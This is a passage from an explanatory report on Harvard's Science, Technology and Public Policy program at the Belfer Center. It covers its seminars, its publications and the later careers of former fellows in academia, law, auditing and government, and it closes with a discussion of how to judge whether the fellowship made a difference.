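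The seminar series is part of STPP's output, but Schneier's essay is not the work of an STPP fellow. It is also hard to say what the seminars achieved, because STPP did not record some of them, including Schneier's talk and O'Neil's on auditing.

### Other work on technology

In 2021 STPP also counted among its significant publications a book on the origins of "technoscientific revolutions" that Narayanamurti, its director emeritus, wrote with Jeffrey Tsao. The subject is close to what Brooks called policy for science, since a government that understands how breakthroughs happen can better choose which research to fund. The other book STPP singled out that year was about low-carbon energy in China.

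Much of the Belfer Center's cybersecurity research belongs to programs other than STPP. Trey Herr had been a fellow of the Cybersecurity Project before he gave an AI Cyber Lunch talk on how too much security can hamper a company, according to the center's *AI Cyber Lunch* notice. His biography in the notice lists no STPP appointment, although the project was part of STPP in its early years.

O'Neil is the only STPP fellow whose AI work appears in the program's entries in the center's annual reports for 2021 and 2022. The AI researchers who arrived in 2024 were ETSAGP fellows. STPP held a workshop called "Designing AI with Dignity" in fall 2022 and was planning another for the following spring on AI, insurance and climate change, according to the Belfer Center's *Annual Report 2022* (2022). The second workshop would have combined O'Neil's work on insurance with the climate research that now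 dominates the program.

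## Where fellows went afterwards

Twelve STPP and ENRP fellows left the Belfer Center in summer 2022. Six of them wrote farewell notes, which the Belfer Center (2022) published with news of their plans.

The announcement names destinations for five of the six, three of them universities. Alejandro Nuñez-Jimenez joined ETH Zurich as a senior researcher on hydrogen, Bo Bai was an assistant professor at Beijing Normal University, and Xin Sun went back to Tsinghua University for the last year of his doctorate. Priyank Lathwal joined the World Bank through its Young Professionals Program. Jonathan Moch had started at the US State Department in March, where he worked on climate diplomacy. Jing Chen planned to keep studying how China could phase out coal power, but the announcement doesn't name an employer.

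None of the five went into business or civil society. But the sample is small and probably makes the outcomes look better than they were, because it covers only fellows who chose to write, and those still looking for work had less reason to. These were also only first moves after the fellowship, and two were temporary from the start: Moch was on another fellowship, and Sun was returning to the university he had come from. That leaves at most four new jobs among the twelve. The announcement also doesn't separate STPP's fellows from ENRP's, so some of the twelve may never have had an STPP appointment.

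All six worked on energy and climate, so their notes are little help to someone planning a career in technology policy. The departing fellow closest to that field was Jeff Tsao, who was not among the six. He is presumably the Jeffrey Tsao who wrote the book on technoscientific revolutions with Narayanamurti.

### The cybersecurity fellows of 2010–2014

An older group gives a better view of technology careers. Explorations in Cyber International Relations, a project that Narayanamurti co-led while directing STPP, ran on a five-year, $10 million Pentagon grant, according to the Belfer Center's *Summer 2013 Newsletter* (2013). In *The Final Report* (2015), Nazli Choucri, the MIT political scientist who led the project with him, listed the 56 people it had trained and where they were by 2015. Most were students, and five were STPP fellows.

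| Fellow | Type of STPP fellowship | Position in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Ellis | Postdoctoral | Still at STPP |
| Lucas Kello | Postdoctoral | Senior lecturer at Oxford |
| Vivek Mohan | Postdoctoral | Privacy and data security lawyer at Sidley Austin |
| Michael Sechrist | Predoctoral | Vice president for threat and risk management at State Street, a Boston bank |
| Aadya Shukla | Predoctoral | Associate of a Belfer Center cyber project |

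Choucri's list is better evidence than the 2022 announcement because it does not depend on who chose to write a farewell note. However, its labels are imprecise: Mohan had a law degree rather than a research doctorate, and Choucri elsewhere describes Sechrist as a master's student.

### Universities

Kello and Ellis both became professors in the field they had worked on at STPP. Kello is now Professor of Technology and Geopolitics at Oxford, where he directs a cybersecurity research center sponsored by the British government's National Cyber Security Centre and a public research council, according to the university's *Lucas Kello* page. During his fellowship he published an article on what he called the cyber revolution. His first book (2017) expanded this into a general account of how new technology changes relations between states, and his second (2022) examined why governments have struggled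 to prevent cyber conflict.

Ellis, who criticized bug bounties at the AI Cyber Lunch, is an associate professor of communication studies at Northeastern University. He had long been interested in software flaws. At STPP he was preparing a teaching case on how people who find such flaws should disclose them, and drafting a book on the security of the mail, the power grid and other infrastructure. The book came out in 2020, according to Data & Society's *Ryan Ellis* page.

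Laura Diaz Anadon is more prominent than either, but she does not seem to have been an STPP fellow. STPP can fairly count her as a success among its former staff. She came to the Kennedy School in 2007 as a master's student with a doctorate in chemical engineering. Holdren then used a foundation grant to hire her to run a research project on energy innovation, and she rose to associate director of STPP, according to the Belfer Center's newsletter profile *Laura Diaz Anadon*. In 2013 the Kennedy School made her an assistant professor. She now holds the chair in climate change policy at Cambridge and is vice-chair of the European Union's scientific advisory board on climate, according to the Bennett School's *Prof Laura Diaz Anadon* page.

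Kelly Sims Gallagher came to the Kennedy School as a postdoctoral fellow after finishing her doctorate in 2003, though it is unclear which program appointed her. She worked there as a lecturer and program director, and became dean of the Fletcher School at Tufts University in 2024. Her field is also energy and climate, and she has long been interested in how clean technology spreads in China.

That leaves two confirmed STPP fellows who became professors of technology policy or something close to it.

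### Industry and civil society

Judging by the public record, Mohan has had the most successful business career of the five cybersecurity fellows. He headed information security law at Apple and is now a partner at the law firm Gibson Dunn, where he co-chairs the AI practice. Gibson Dunn's *Vivek Mohan* page places his five years as a fellow and associate at the Kennedy School's "Cybersecurity Project", while *Vivek Mohan* in the Chambers directory of lawyers places them at STPP. Both are probably right, since Choucri lists him under STPP and a cyber project together.

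Alexander Klimburg was a research fellow of both STPP and the Cyber Security Project, and by 2018 he was running the cyber policy program at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank, according to the CYBERSEC Forum's *Alexander Klimburg* page.

O'Neil's later work has the most to do with AI, but little of it can be traced to STPP. Her auditing firm, ORCAA, was already about five years old when her fellowship began. She told SuperDataScience that she had expected companies to hire her once they realized their hiring software might break discrimination law, but that this did not really happen. Much of ORCAA's work came instead from class-action lawyers and state attorneys general.

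Her nonprofit, OCEAN, began after the fellowship. In 2025 a representative of TikTok asked her, for the third time, to help defend the company against claims that it had harmed young women. She refused because she thought the claims were true, and realized she would rather work for the other side, which could not afford to hire her. OCEAN now offers data analysis to lawyers who represent people harmed by technology companies. One of these lawyers represents parents whose children killed themselves after talking to AI chatbots.

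Companies in such cases often argue that the person would have come to harm anyway. OCEAN tells the lawyers which records to demand from the company, then looks for evidence that the same thing is happening to a whole class of users. This is again an adversarial audit, but for plaintiffs with little money. Its weakness is that somebody still has to pay for it. O'Neil said lawyers are happy to accept free help, but it is hard to persuade foundations to fund it.

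ORCAA's prospects may be improving. Illinois and Connecticut have passed auditing laws that take effect in 2027, so more companies may soon need an auditor.

Mohan and O'Neil work on opposite sides of the same kind of case. Mohan represents companies under investigation by state attorneys general and federal regulators, while O'Neil provides attorneys general with the statistics. Their careers don't show whether an STPP fellowship leads people toward a particular side on AI regulation.

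### Government

Allan Friedman, who led federal work on the software bill of materials (SBOM), has the best-known government career of anyone associated with STPP, but he was probably not an STPP fellow. Tantor's *Allan Friedman*, an audiobook publisher's biography, describes him as a Belfer Center fellow who worked on the Pentagon-funded cyber project. STPP's director co-led that project, and its publications include a 2010 paper by Friedman on the trade-off between attacking and defending computer systems. However, Choucri does not list him among its STPP fellows, and none of his biographies mentions an STPP appointment.

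After Harvard he worked at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and George Washington University. He then became director of cybersecurity initiatives at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, and later moved to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

An SBOM is a machine-readable list of the components inside a piece of software. Most software includes code its maker took from somewhere else. If researchers find a dangerous flaw in a widely used component, a hospital with an SBOM for each of its devices can search the lists to see which devices contain it. Without SBOMs, the hospital has to ask every supplier and wait for answers. The lists narrow the search considerably, but they don't show whether an attacker could exploit the flaw in a particular device.

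An SBOM is of limited use if every supplier writes it differently, so much of Friedman's job was getting companies and governments to agree on a common approach. CISA described his role as coordinating this effort around the world and across industries. The Institute for Security and Technology's later biography, *Dr. Allan Friedman*, also credits him with turning the SBOM from "a niche idea" into an established part of security policy, and with influencing the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act and national strategies in Japan, India and Korea. Defense Priorities' *Allan Friedman* page also uses the phrase "niche idea", so he probably wrote it himself. The biography's account may still be true, but CISA's is safer to rely on.

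Friedman has since left government. He advises the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, works as principal consultant at the firm OpenCodex, and teaches part-time at Indiana University.

Leisel Bogan also went from the Belfer Center to CISA, as a senior technical advisor. The Shorenstein Center's *Leisel Bogan* page describes her as a research fellow under Ash Carter but doesn't name her program. It was most likely TAPP, which Carter led, so she is useful only as a comparison. She was also well connected before she arrived, having been chief of staff to former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and advised Senator Mark Warner on cybersecurity.

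The two clearest routes from the Belfer Center into federal cybersecurity work cannot be credited to STPP. Moch's move to the State Department is better evidence of a route from STPP and ENRP into government, though it was into climate policy work.

### Did the fellowship make the difference?

The 2022 fellows wrote farewell notes for their host, the center, to publish, and people tend to be polite in such notes. They wrote warmly about their time there but said little about its effect on their careers. Five of the six praised the people they had met. Bai described a concrete result, a joint study with other fellows of the carbon footprint of battery manufacturing. Lathwal said the center had taught him "to be bold" with problems that lack simple answers. Only Moch linked the fellowship to his next job, where he said its lessons were already "an invaluable resource". None of the six said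 that the fellowship had got them their next job.

The bigger difficulty is that the program picks people who would probably have found good jobs without it. *Ryan Ellis CV* (Ellis, 2022) shows that Lewis Branscomb, the former STPP director, was on Ellis's dissertation committee at the University of California, San Diego. Ellis's dissertation was already about protecting critical infrastructure, the subject of his later book. Kello had a doctorate from Oxford before he returned there to teach, and O'Neil had written a bestseller.

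The list of names is also biased, because professors and law partners have public biographies that mention their old fellowships, while people who left the field or spent two years looking for work usually do not. Any collection of alumni stories, including this one, will therefore make a fellowship look better than it is.

A fair test of the fellowship's effect would compare fellows with the applicants who only just missed out. If eight of ten fellows had good policy jobs five years later, and so did seven of the ten runners-up, STPP could truthfully advertise a success rate of 80 percent. But the fellowship would have changed the outcome for about one person in ten, and with groups this small even that could be luck. Many of the runners-up would have taken fellowships elsewhere, so the test would compare STPP with the next-best offer, which is the right comparison for an applicant holding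 two offers. The Belfer Center presumably keeps its old applications and could try this at little cost, though it would have to pool several years to get useful numbers.

Until someone does, the best guess is that the effect varies a lot with career stage. It was probably close to nothing for O'Neil, who already had a firm and a reputation. It was probably modest for Kello and Ellis, who were paid to turn research into publications at the point when young academics most need them. The effect looks largest for Diaz Anadon, who arrived as a chemical engineer and left as a professor of public policy. But she also had a master's degree from the school and several years on its staff, which probably did more for her than ten months as a fellow.
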